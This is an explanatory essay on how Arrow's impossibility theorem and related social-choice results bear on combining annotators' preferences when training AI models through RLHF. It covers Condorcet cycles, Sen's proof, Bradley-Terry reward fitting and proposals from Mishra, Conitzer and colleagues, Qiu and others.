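# Ways around Arrow's impossibility theorem for AI value aggregation: weaker independence, restricted preferences and cardinal utility

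## What did Arrow prove, and where does AI training aggregate judgments?

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn many people's preferences into one decision. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that when there are three or more options, no rule for combining everyone's rankings into a single group ranking can meet all of a short list of conditions, each of which looks mild on its own.

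The theorem matters for AI because developers shape the behaviour of language models by asking many people which of two answers they prefer. These people often disagree, and training merges their judgments into a single objective. To get around the theorem in this setting, researchers have suggested weakening one of Arrow's conditions, choosing by lottery, assuming that people's preferences follow some pattern, or collecting information on how strongly people feel.

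### Three annotators and a cycle

Suppose a developer asks three annotators (the people who judge a model's outputs for training) to rank three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. From best to worst, annotator 1 ranks them ABC, annotator 2 BCA and annotator 3 CAB. The developer compares the responses two at a time and goes with the majority. Annotators 1 and 3 prefer A to B, and annotators 1 and 2 prefer B to C. So A should rank above C, but annotators 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever response the developer picks, two of the three annotators prefer the same other response.

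This pattern, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Each annotator is consistent, and the inconsistency appears only when the developer counts the votes. Arrow began *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* with the same pattern, using disarmament, cold war and hot war as the three options. He also cited a case then before the US Congress, whose members were choosing between no federal aid to schools, aid for public schools only, and aid for both public and parochial schools.

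A cycle makes the winner depend on the order of the comparisons. If the developer first takes the majority's choice from A and B, and then from B and C, the final is between A and B, and A wins. If the developer starts with A and C, and then B and C, the final is between C and B, and B wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) uses this example to explain one of Arrow's reasons for wanting a collective ranking without cycles, which is that the final choice should not depend on how someone divided up the options.

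Earlier writers, from Condorcet and his contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda to Duncan Black in the 1940s, had studied voting rules one at a time, working out the properties of each. Arrow instead wrote down properties that a good rule ought to have and asked which rules have them.

### Arrow's conditions

The alternatives are the things people compare. Here they are three responses, but they could also be whole policies for how a model should behave. A profile lists each person's preferences over the same alternatives, such as ABC, BCA, CAB. A social welfare function is a rule that turns each profile of rankings into one collective ranking. The designer has to choose the rule before seeing the rankings, so it must give an output for every possible profile.

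Rankings carry only ordinal information, that is, an order and nothing else. If annotator 1 thinks A superb, B nearly as good and C dangerous, the ranking ABC keeps the order and drops the gaps. Cardinal information also gives the relative size of differences. Arrow left it out on purpose. He assumed that utility is "not measurable in any sense relevant to welfare economics", and he later argued that adding one person's utility to another's makes no sense. (The economist Amartya Sen afterwards extended the framework to take in utilities.)

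Arrow restated his conditions in 1963, and textbooks have since settled on this form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule must handle every possible profile. With three people, three alternatives and ties allowed, that makes 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.
- Social ordering: the output is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle. Any two alternatives must be comparable, and the ranking must be transitive: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
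- The Pareto condition (in full, weak Pareto): if everyone strictly prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank A against C.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every profile.

Independence is the least familiar of the five. In the profile BAC, CAB, BCA, annotator 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A, just as in the cycle. Only B's position has changed, so independence requires the rule to order A and C the same way in both profiles.

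Arrow proved that with at least three alternatives and finitely many people, no social welfare function meets all five conditions. With only two alternatives, majority rule meets all five. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) sets out Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that majority rule is then the only rule that treats all people alike, treats both alternatives alike and responds to any added support.

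A social ordering permits ties, so a rule could rank A, B and C equally for the profile that produced the cycle, but applying such ties to other profiles conflicts with the Pareto condition and independence. Suppose the rule ties A and C whenever annotator 1 prefers A and annotators 2 and 3 prefer C. In the profile ABC, BCA, BCA, everyone puts B above C, so B beats C by the Pareto condition. A and C tie, so B also beats A. In the profile ACB, CBA, CBA, everyone puts C above B, and A and C still tie, so A beats B. But in both profiles annotator 1 prefers A to B and the others prefer B to A, so independence requires the same result for A against B. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* gives the general version of this argument, which shows that when people submit rankings without ties, a rule that meets the Pareto condition and independence can never output a tie between any two alternatives.

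In Arrow's theorem, a person is a dictator if the collective ranking always agrees with his strict preferences, whatever the reason. This definition is weaker than the word suggests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three in which one member always copies whoever sits nearest. He is always in the majority, so he is technically a dictator, though he has no influence. Under unrestricted domain, a dictator can't be this harmless, because the domain includes profiles where he disagrees with everyone else and his ranking still prevails.

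Arrow regarded the conditions as value judgments and accepted that some of them do not suit every problem, so a designer may legitimately give one up. He defended unrestricted domain, for instance, because a designer may know nothing about people's tastes in advance, but he agreed that the requirement should be narrower when the designer does know something. The political scientist William Riker took the theorem as evidence that government by the will of the people is an incoherent idea, while others answer that nobody can reasonably require a rule to meet all five conditions at once.

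### Why the conditions clash

Sen's proof is worth following in full because it is short and each way around the theorem blocks one of its steps. It relies on two definitions of a group's power, which Goldman (1998) gives in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*. A group is *decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B whenever every member does, regardless of how anyone else ranks them. A group is *almost decisive* for A over B if the collective ranking puts A above B when every member ranks A above B and everyone outside the group ranks B above A.

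Being almost decisive over a single pair looks like a small privilege. The spread step of the proof turns it into power over everything.

Let G be a group that is almost decisive for A over B, and take any profile in which all members of G rank A above C. The outsiders may rank A and C however they like. Now change the profile by moving only B. Members of G put B between A and C, and outsiders put B at the top. Unrestricted domain guarantees that the rule has an output for this altered profile, and that output follows in four moves:

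1. A ranks above B, because G is almost decisive for A over B and every outsider disagrees.
2. B ranks above C, by the Pareto condition, because everyone now agrees on it.
3. A therefore ranks above C, by transitivity, which is part of social ordering.
4. Nobody changed their mind about A against C, so by independence A ranks above C in the original profile too.

So G is fully decisive for A over C. Moving A instead of B shows that G is also decisive for C over B. Here, members of G rank C first, A second and B third, while everyone else ranks A last. Repeating these two steps covers all six ordered pairs among A, B and C, and substituting other alternatives one at a time extends the result to every pair.

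Suppose the alternatives are whole policies for a chatbot, and a developer gives a panel of doctors the last word between two policies that differ only in their medical advice. If the developer's rule meets Arrow's conditions, the doctors also have the last word between policies that differ only in how the chatbot talks about religion, which nobody intended. The rule can't confine the panel's authority to medicine, because independence lets it use only the rankings of the two policies being compared. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends the step in Arrow's proof where authority spreads from one pair to others. It covers rules that work from a sample of a population's judgments, with AI alignment as the application. Its conclusion holds with a probability that approaches one as the sample grows.

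The contraction step starts from a decisive group G with at least two members and shows that some smaller group inside it is decisive as well. Split G into two parts, G1 and G2, and consider this profile:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G1 | A B C |
| G2 | B C A |
| Everyone else | C A B |

These are the three annotators' rankings, now spread over three groups. Unrestricted domain allows the proof to use them. All of G ranks B above C, and G is decisive, so the collective ranking puts B above C. Social ordering requires A and C to be comparable, which leaves two cases.

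If A ranks above C, then G1 has prevailed over everyone else, who all prefer C to A. By independence, A ranks above C in every profile with this split, so G1 is almost decisive for A over C. By the spread step, G1 is decisive over all pairs.

If C ranks above or level with A, then B ranks above A by transitivity, because B ranks above C. Only G2 prefers B to A, so G2 is almost decisive for B over A. By the spread step, G2 too is decisive over all pairs.

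By the Pareto condition, the whole population is a decisive group. When a decisive group is split in two, one part is still decisive, and that part can be split again until one person remains. With 1,000 annotators and roughly equal splits, this takes ten rounds. The remaining person is decisive over every pair and is therefore a dictator, which violates non-dictatorship. *Social Choice Theory, Arrow Possibility Theorem* (2011), a set of lecture notes after Sen, uses the same argument for rankings without ties.

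*Sen's proofs of the Arrow and Gibbard theorems* (Piggins, 2017) points out that the spread step needs transitivity only for strict preferences, whereas the contraction step also needs it for ties. The contraction step therefore fails if a designer lets ties be intransitive, so that A and C could be level and B above C without B being above A. But the philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that what remains is hardly better than a dictator. Some fixed group gets its way whenever its members all agree, and any single member can stop the collective ranking from going strictly against his own preference. If that group contains all three annotators in the cycle, every pair comes out level because someone objects to each strict ranking, and a developer would learn only that people disagree.

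Arrow's theorem also requires a finite number of people. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* proves the theorem by showing that the decisive groups form an ultrafilter. This means that the whole population is decisive, that for any group either it or everyone outside it is decisive, but not both, and that the overlap of any two decisive groups is decisive. In a finite population, such a collection always includes a group of one. In an infinite population, decisive groups could keep shrinking without ever reaching a single person, but AI developers have a finite number of annotators, so this exception is of no practical use.

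Arrow's proof needs less variety in preferences than the unrestricted domain condition allows. It uses only a few arrangements of three alternatives at a time, so ruling out a few eccentric profiles is not enough to escape the theorem. If people might still hold every combination of rankings over some three alternatives, the proof applies to those three, and one person dictates the group's ranking of them.

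### How RLHF turns comparisons into one score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model against a reward learned from people's judgments of its outputs. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard pipeline, which begins with a base model, usually a language model trained to predict text and then further trained on examples of good answers. For any prompt, the base model assigns a probability to each possible response.

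First the developer collects comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. When annotators rank several responses, developers often split the ranking into pairs.

The developer then fits a reward model, a function that gives each response one score. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one response is preferred to another is a logistic function of the difference in their scores. Writing r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x:

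$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Equal scores give a chance of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Fitting means choosing the reward model's parameters θ so as to minimise the following loss over the dataset D, where y⁺ stands for the response the annotator preferred and y⁻ for the one he rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D} \log\left(1 + e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+) - r_\theta(x,y^-))}\right)$$

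A comparison adds little to the loss when the preferred response has the higher score (0.13 if it leads by 2 points) and a lot when it has the lower score (2.13 if it trails by 2). Fitting adjusts the scores to minimize the total loss.

Finally the developer trains the language model to produce responses with high scores. In this step researchers call the model a policy, written π. The policy maximises its expected score minus a penalty for drifting away from the base model:

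$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger β weakens the penalty, so training shifts the model more strongly towards the top-scoring responses. If training reached its exact optimum, each response's probability would be its base-model probability multiplied by e^(β × score), then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

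### Where the disagreement goes

The loss function merges different people's judgments. Each entry in the dataset records a prompt, a winning response and a losing response, but not who judged them. The loss sums over all entries equally, and training on it produces one score per response.

If 60% of the comparisons between responses A and B favour A, the best fit gives A a lead of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The lead is the same whether every annotator wavered but leaned slightly towards A, or 60% of them firmly wanted A and 40% firmly wanted B, so the scores alone cannot distinguish the two cases.

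Optimisation can then magnify the result. If the base model was equally likely to give either response, the trained model gives A 60% of the time with β set to 1, which happens to match the annotators' split. With β set to 10, it gives A about 98% of the time, so the 40% who wanted B almost never get it. Halpern and colleagues warn that when β is large, a small gap in scores can move a large amount of probability, so aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model become serious in the policy.

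The result is worse for the cycle. If each of the three annotators compares all three pairs, A beats B two times out of three, as B does C and C does A. To match those frequencies, A's score would have to exceed B's by log 2 (about 0.69), B's would have to exceed C's by the same amount, and C's would have to exceed A's by the same amount, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and so predicts an even split on every pair, although every pair has a two-to-one majority. Training then leaves the relative chances of A, B and C as they were in the base model, so those chances determine which response users are likely to see, despite the annotators' nine clear judgments.

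Many developers discard disagreement even earlier. According to Halpern and colleagues, developers of prominent deployments often keep only the majority's choice on each pair before fitting a model, because they regard the minority labels as noise. A 60–40 split and a unanimous vote therefore get the same label.

That view is reasonable for some prompts. Suppose that one of two answers to a factual question is correct and that each annotator, judging independently, has a two-thirds chance of choosing it. A majority of three is then right about 74% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows. This result, Condorcet's jury theorem, supports pooling judgments about arithmetic or whether code works. But it applies only when there is a right answer that everyone is trying to find. When annotators differ over how blunt a chatbot should be about somebody's religion,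 or whether it should help with a legal but distasteful request, the minority has not made an error, and adding annotators does not bring the majority closer to a right answer. Halpern and colleagues likewise argue that where annotators inherently disagree, fitting a reward model is a way of aggregating preferences and not only estimation.

The problem remains when a developer trains against written principles instead of thousands of individual labels, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. Somebody still has to decide which principles to include and which one prevails when two conflict, so the aggregation moves from the labels to the principles.

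A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and ranking by score can't produce a cycle, so the model satisfies Arrow's social ordering condition. It must therefore violate another of his conditions. In the standard method this is independence, because under idealised conditions the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses as a Borda count would. RLHF as developers practise it is therefore already one way around the theorem, though few developers chose it for that reason. The alternatives give up something different. For example, Nash learning from human feedback optimises the policy directly against pairwise preferences instead of giving each response a single score.

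| What the designer gives up | Where the proof stops | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | A result in one profile no longer carries over to others | Rules that use whole rankings, such as the Borda count; weaker versions of independence |
| Social ordering | The contraction step has no complete, transitive ranking to work on | Lotteries over alternatives, such as maximal lotteries; Nash learning |
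| Unrestricted domain | The profiles that the proof needs, above all the cycle, may never arise | Restricted domains on which majority rule is consistent |
| Ordinal information (part of Arrow's framework, not one of the five conditions) | Two profiles with identical rankings can differ in utilities, and so in outcome | Cardinal utilities with some interpersonal comparability |
| Pareto condition | The whole population need not be decisive, so there is nothing to contract | None of the main proposals; the ranking could go against a unanimous preference |
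| Non-dictatorship | Nowhere: the proof ends in a dictator | One person's ranking, for instance the developer's, settles every comparison |

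## Does the theorem apply to an AI system trained on many people's judgments?

A training pipeline does not look much like a social welfare function, because its annotators seldom rank the same responses and it produces a model that answers prompts rather than a collective ranking. Researchers have disagreed for more than a decade about whether Arrow's theorem limits what AI developers can do.

### Mishra's argument about democratic RLHF

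Mishra (2023) argues in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* that the theorem applies. Mishra grants that the annotators fairly represent a model's users and that each can rank its outputs, then asks whether any voting rule could combine their rankings while treating all annotators alike. Citing Arrow's theorem, Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically through RLHF.

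This conclusion goes further than the theorem. Many rules, including the Borda count, treat everyone alike, a property called anonymity. The Borda count violates only one of Arrow's conditions, independence. So the theorem rules out democratic RLHF only if democracy requires independence, and Mishra does not argue that it does.

The developer still has to pick a rule, and the pick matters. In Mishra's example, 30% of annotators rank three outputs ABC, 45% rank them BCA and 25% rank them CAB. These are the three rankings from the Condorcet cycle, with majorities of 55%, 75% and 70%. If only first places count, B wins with 45%. If the rule eliminates the output with the fewest first places and passes its votes on, C drops out and A wins with 55%. (Mishra's text has the two winners the wrong way round.)

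Mishra therefore wants developers to publish their voting rules, for instance in the model card, a document describing how a model was made and what it is for. This is sensible advice whether or not the theorem applies, because when two companies' models behave differently, an outside auditor can't otherwise tell whether the annotators disagreed or the companies combined their judgments differently.

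### Sen's liberal paradox

Mishra's other argument rests on a theorem that Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen asked whether a group can let people decide matters private to them. His condition of minimal liberalism requires that at least two people each decide how the group ranks at least one pair of alternatives. He proved that no rule can satisfy this condition, the Pareto condition and unrestricted domain together.

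Sen's own example was about who should read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but it also works for chatbots. Suppose a developer can switch on crude jokes for Ruth only (R), for Sam only (S) or for neither (N). Ruth hates crude jokes and would prefer that nobody get them, but she would rather get them herself than let Sam have them, because he would enjoy them too much. Her ranking is NRS. Sam loves crude jokes and thinks Ruth needs them even more than he does, so his ranking is RSN.

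R and N differ only in what Ruth's chatbot does, so her preference rules out R. S and N differ only in what Sam's does, so his preference rules out N. Both of them prefer R to S, so the Pareto condition rules out S, and the developer has nothing left to choose. Relaxing transitivity or independence helps with Arrow's theorem but not here, because this argument uses neither condition.

In Mishra's version, two annotators judge three statements about whether a political party is fascist, but the rankings as printed produce no conflict. One annotator ranks them "it's complicated", "fascist", "not fascist", and the other ranks them "not fascist", "it's complicated", "fascist". Their rights exclude "fascist" and "it's complicated", but "not fascist" remains because there is nothing they both prefer to it. A more basic problem is that what a chatbot tells everybody about a party is not private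 to any annotator.

Ordinary RLHF does not meet Sen's liberal condition, because no annotator can decide any outcome alone. The paradox arises only when a developer adds private rights, for instance by letting each user control their own settings. Ruth then turns the jokes off and Sam turns them on, which gives S, although both prefer R. This violates the Pareto condition only because each also has preferences about the other's chatbot. S would fully satisfy both if they cared only about their own chatbots, and a developer could reasonably ignore their preferences about each other's.

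Sen's theorem shows that every rule fails for some profile of preferences, but not how often such profiles occur. This is much weaker than Mishra's conclusion that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect.

### The dispute over extrapolated volition

Arrow's theorem came up in discussions of AI well before RLHF, in connection with Yudkowsky's plan for a superintelligent AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that the AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. Where these wishes still conflicted, the AI would take account of their strength, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it.

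lukeprog (2011), in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, argued that Arrow's theorem was no obstacle to this plan. Neuroscientists had found, according to the post, that brains encode preferences cardinally, in a natural unit of action potentials per second, whereas Arrow assumed rankings. Wei Dai, a commenter, replied that this missed the difficulty. Multiplying all of a person's utilities by ten leaves his choices unchanged, so his choices can't reveal the right scale for adding his utilities to someone else's. A brain may happen to use a particular scale, but that is no moral reason to adopt it. Another commenter pointed out that a person able to modify himself could multiply his own signals by 100 and gain influence over everyone else.

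The anonymous post *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013) took the opposite view and called Arrow's theorem potentially one of the strongest objections to Yudkowsky's plan. It relied on a 1977 result by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler, who extended the impossibility to cardinal preferences under a continuity condition. In the top-rated reply, Qiaochu Yuan suggested that Arrow's theorem was less relevant than one by John Harsanyi, which derives a weighted sum of utilities from assumptions about choice under risk. Yuan added that Kalai and Schmeidler treat two utility functions as the same if they differ only in zero point and unit. Their theorem therefore does not cover a rule that adds utilities on fixed scales, and the post's author accepted the correction.

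Yuan made the stronger argument in this exchange. Yudkowsky's plan weighs the strength of wishes, so it falls outside Arrow's ordinal framework. Its main gap is that nobody in either discussion could justify a way of setting each person's scale. The plan also gives up unrestricted domain, because Yudkowsky wanted the AI to suspend itself or call a programmer if humanity's wishes proved too chaotic. A chatbot can't avoid the problem this way, because a refusal to answer is also a response, which some annotators will rank above the others and some below.

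### Choosing a winner without a ranking

Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) note in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that an impossibility theorem similar to Arrow's holds for rules that pick a single winner or a set of acceptable alternatives. Aggregation can therefore run into a similar problem even if an assistant, which gives one answer at a time, needs only a winner and not a full ranking.

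For such rules, independence takes a slightly different form. If A wins and C loses, then C must also lose in every other profile where each person has the same preference between A and C. Suppose a rule picks A when the annotators' rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB. If every annotator then moves B to last place, the rankings become ACB, CAB and CAB. C must still lose, because no one's preference between A and C has changed. B can't win either, because everyone prefers A to it. So A wins, although two of the three annotators rank C first and the third ranks it second. Annotator 1 has prevailed over both of the others, just as in the proof of Arrow's theorem. If the rule picks B or C in the original profile, the same argument shows a different annotator prevailing over the other two.

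In standard training, the reward model's scores amount to a ranking, not just a choice of winner. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a method that avoids producing a collective ranking. The developer predicts how a representative set of people would rate several candidate responses, picks a winner with a voting rule, and trains the model to imitate the winners. However, the theorem about winners still applies to the voting rule.

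### One profile, and principles as voters

Another objection is that people have only one set of actual preferences, while the proof of Arrow's theorem relies on altered rankings that nobody has to hold. The economist Ian Little argued in 1952 that if tastes change, we may expect a new collective ordering but have no reason to require that it relate to the old one in any particular way.

This is a weak defence for an AI developer, because the same loss function has to handle every prompt, and each prompt has different responses and a different pattern of disagreement. The developer also has to choose the function before seeing the labels.

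Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved in 1976 that an impossibility can arise even within a single profile, provided it is varied enough. Instead of independence they assume neutrality, which means that if people's preferences between A and B follow the same pattern as those between C and D, the collective ranking must treat the two pairs in the same way.

Neutrality is easier to reject than independence, because it stops the rule from considering what the alternatives are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rich Peter and poor Paul. Paul wants some of Peter's money transferred to him, and Peter objects. If Paul were rich and Peter poor, their preferences would be the same. Under neutrality, a rule that approves of taking from the rich to give to the poor must therefore also approve of taking from the poor to give to the rich.

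The single-profile theorems matter more when the voters are not people. Conitzer and colleagues suggest treating the written principles in a method such as Constitutional AI as voters, each with its own ranking of the possible responses. In a 1985 argument about moral reasoning in general, the philosopher Susan Hurley claimed that Arrow's theorem does not apply to such voters. A person might come to prefer a comforting lie to the truth, but the principle of honesty always ranks the truth higher, so the aggregation rule doesn't need to cover cases where that ranking is reversed.

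Hurley's argument removes unrestricted domain, but single-profile theorems don't assume it. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed in 2014 that such theorems may sometimes apply to scientists who choose between theories by fixed criteria such as simplicity and fit to the data. But these theorems assume neutrality, which is hard to defend for principles. Suppose one user asks a chatbot whether an ugly jumper suits him, and another asks whether his scan shows a tumour. In both cases honesty favours the truth and kindness favours a reassuring lie. Neutrality therefore requires the same verdict in both, but most people would want the chatbot to consider how much harm the lie would do. A rule that considers this uses more information than the principles' rankings, so it falls outside Arrow's framework.

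### Separate systems for people who disagree

If people want different things from a chatbot, a developer could give them different chatbots. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who can't agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. The developer could form groups in advance, for instance by country, or collect feedback first and then group people by what they want. If each of the three annotators had a separate model, the cycle would do no harm. Mishra also recommends building models for particular groups of users instead of one for everybody.

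A milder version keeps one model but lets it offer several answers. Some voting rules pick a small set of alternatives that represents the voters as a whole, and the model could list all of them. This works for a controversial question, but not for a task that the model can do in only one way.

Splitting people up does not always remove the disagreement, because any group larger than one person still has to combine its members' preferences. A national government may need a single system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals may conflict, as Conitzer and colleagues warn. Some requests also affect people other than the user. If a man wants his assistant to write messages in his neighbour's name, doing so ignores the neighbour's preferences. Someone has to decide the limits of personalisation, and people disagree about what those limits should be.

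### Conitzer and colleagues' conclusion

In a paper that came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley, Conitzer and colleagues do not treat Arrow's theorem as a reason to give up on combining people's preferences. They take the research since Arrow to show that a rule that works from rankings and avoids dictators, small ruling groups and individual vetoes has to weaken independence. Many rules do so, and they can disagree completely. In the paper's example of 23 voters and three alternatives, three well-known rules each produce a different winner.

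They therefore want developers to openly choose a rule for combining preferences. RLHF now combines them as a side effect of fitting a reward model. One of their proposals is to have a jury rank the responses to each prompt, combine the jurors' rankings with a stated social welfare function, and train the reward model on the result. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments, so it does not show whether a model trained this way would behave better.

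### Sampled people and sampled issues

A jury would differ from the simplest version of RLHF, in which one annotator judges the responses to each prompt, so no prompt has a profile in Arrow's sense. In that version, the reward model combines different people's preferences only when it generalises from one prompt to another.

*Representative Social Choice*, by Tianyi Qiu, restates the aggregation problem for this situation. It assumes a large population and a large set of issues, each with N possible outcomes. An issue could be a prompt, and its outcomes the possible responses. The developer draws issues at random, with important ones more likely to come up, and collects one randomly chosen person's ranking of the outcomes for each issue drawn. From this sample, a mechanism must produce a collective ranking for every issue, including unsampled ones. The mechanism can choose only from a limited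 set of candidates, each of which gives a ranking for every issue. For a language model, the candidates are those that the model could be trained to express.

With two outcomes per issue, majority vote works well. The mechanism picks the candidate that agrees with the most labels in the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ, this candidate's agreement with the whole population is within 2ε of the best possible, as long as the number of labels n is large enough:

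$$n \ge \frac{c}{\epsilon^2}\, V \left(\log V + \log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here c is a constant and V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of issues on which the candidates can produce every possible combination of answers. A more flexible model needs more labels because it can more easily fit chance patterns in a small sample.

Developers usually collect comparisons between two responses, but this result is less encouraging for them than it looks because it treats every pair as a separate issue. Suppose the three annotators' nine judgments cover three such issues, and the candidates are the rankings of A, B and C. Then ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with five of the nine labels, so majority vote ends in a three-way tie. The majority preferences still form a cycle, even though independence can't fail when an issue has only two outcomes.

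With three or more outcomes per issue, the impossibility returns. If every combination of rankings is an available candidate, no mechanism can meet all of these conditions for every population:

- Pareto: if everyone prefers A to B on some issue, the mechanism does not choose a candidate with B above A when swapping those two would put A above B.
- Independence: if people's rankings on one issue change but the split between A and B stays the same, the collective order of A and B stays the same.
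- Convergence: unless the population is split exactly evenly between A and B, the mechanism settles on one order for them.

Each condition must hold with probability approaching one as the sample grows. Non-dictatorship is not listed as a condition because it holds automatically. The sample doesn't record who gave which ranking, so no minority can always get its way. To prove the result, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal blocks, each made up of people who agree with one another, and treats each block as one of Arrow's voters.

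Convergence is the condition a developer might most readily drop. If 60% of people prefer A to B, a mechanism that deliberately puts A first 60% of the time violates convergence, and some developers may want such a mechanism.

The assumption that every combination of rankings is available is also unrealistic, since a model trained to be cautious about one drug will probably be cautious about similar drugs. Qiu's stronger theorem drops this assumption. Qiu calls the order "A above B" privileged if swapping A and B in any available candidate that ranks B above A always gives another available candidate. The theorem requires independence and convergence only for pairs privileged in both directions. The impossibility then holds whenever the privileged orders on some issue form a cycle through three or more outcomes. Without such a cycle, some sets of candidates allow a mechanism that meets all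 the conditions, but it is not known whether all of them do. Qiu suggests that language models' ingrained habits create privileged orders, but does not measure whether these orders form cycles in practice.

Both theorems assume that the sample comes from the right population. According to Mishra, about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. A developer can't learn the views of people who weren't asked, however it combines the labels.

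### Should preferences be the thing to combine?

Some critics think that combining preferences is the wrong goal. The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that developers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. He considered principles that different cultures already agree on, such as human rights, and principles that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. Both approaches aim at agreement, so there would be little left to aggregate. But widespread agreement tends to be about general principles. Nearly everyone accepts that a chatbot should not help a torturer, but that does not settle how blunt it should be about someone's religion. Gabriel's third approach was social choice, which brings back Arrow's problem.

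*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to using preferences as the input. A preference for one response over another leaves out the reasons for it, such as whether the annotator found the other response cruel or merely dull. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning that a person can't weigh them on a common scale and so has no complete ranking. Arrow's framework then doesn't apply, because it requires a complete ranking from each person. Nor can anyone rank everything that a general-purpose assistant might do, and people who lose under a rule they never agreed to have little reason to accept the outcome.

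Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, as a doctor or a teacher does, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. Negotiation has an advantage over counting labels because people can give reasons, change their minds and make compromises that were not among the original options. If negotiation fails, however, the negotiators need a rule for choosing between the remaining drafts. If three factions rank three drafts ABC, BCA and CAB, they face the same problem as the three annotators.

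## What is gained and lost by relaxing independence of irrelevant alternatives?

Dropping independence is the most common way around Arrow's theorem, partly because independence is the least well defended of the theorem's five conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surprisingly few people have tried to justify independence since Arrow published his proof.

### Arrow's reasons for independence

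Arrow first argued for independence of irrelevant alternatives with the example of an election in which a candidate dies after the vote. He wrote that the choice among the survivors should not depend on how people ranked the dead candidate. That plausible claim supports a different condition, in which voters' preferences stay the same and only the list of available candidates gets shorter. Arrow's condition keeps the list fixed and compares two profiles in which people hold different opinions of some third candidate. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused the two conditions, though others have since defended Arrow.

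A rule can keep the remaining options in the same order when one is withdrawn and still violate Arrow's independence condition. Suppose a developer scores a fixed list of responses by Borda count, then withdraws one and keeps the scores of the rest. The order of the rest doesn't change, but their scores still depend on how people ranked the withdrawn response.

In 1963 Arrow added a second argument, that collective judgments should rest on observable behaviour. We can observe people's preferences among the available alternatives, but not their preferences about alternatives that could never happen. Hansson replied that this argument supports only a much weaker condition than Arrow's, which applies to every subset of the alternatives, not just the available ones. For example, if an annotator ranks A, B and C, the developer can see where she put B, but under independence he can't use B's position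 to order A and C.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie objected in 2003 that Arrow's defenders use "irrelevant" in two senses. Suppose we want to know whether Americans in 2000 preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. How they ranked either man against Abraham Lincoln doesn't matter, because Lincoln wasn't running. But independence also excludes how they ranked the two against Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and whom some voters seriously considered.

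Mackie's objection is strong for elections and weaker for language models. Nader was on the ballot because he ran for president. A response is in a training dataset because the developer's sampler happened to produce it, out of an enormous number of responses that the model could have given. If the order of A and B depends on C, it depends partly on luck and partly on whoever runs the sampler. This is a better argument for independence than either of Arrow's. Independence would also make disputes cheaper to settle, since a developer unsure about A and B could collect more labels on that pair and ignore everything else. (Another defence is that rules without independence are easier for voters to manipulate, as the Borda count notoriously is.)

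### Luce's condition of the same name

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed a condition in 1959 that many writers also call independence of irrelevant alternatives. It concerns the probabilities with which someone chooses. If a person picks A twice as often as B when those are the only options, she must still pick A twice as often as B from a longer menu. The Bradley-Terry model is the two-option case of Luce's model, and for pairs it implies a rule about odds:

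$$\frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)} = \frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)}$$

The rule multiplies odds, so if A beats B by 3 to 2 and B beats C by 3 to 2, then A must beat C by 9 to 4, or about 69% of the time. A divided population's preferences may not follow this rule. In the three annotators' cycle, A beats B by 2 to 1 and B beats C by 2 to 1, so the rule implies that A beats C by 4 to 1, but A loses to C by 2 to 1.

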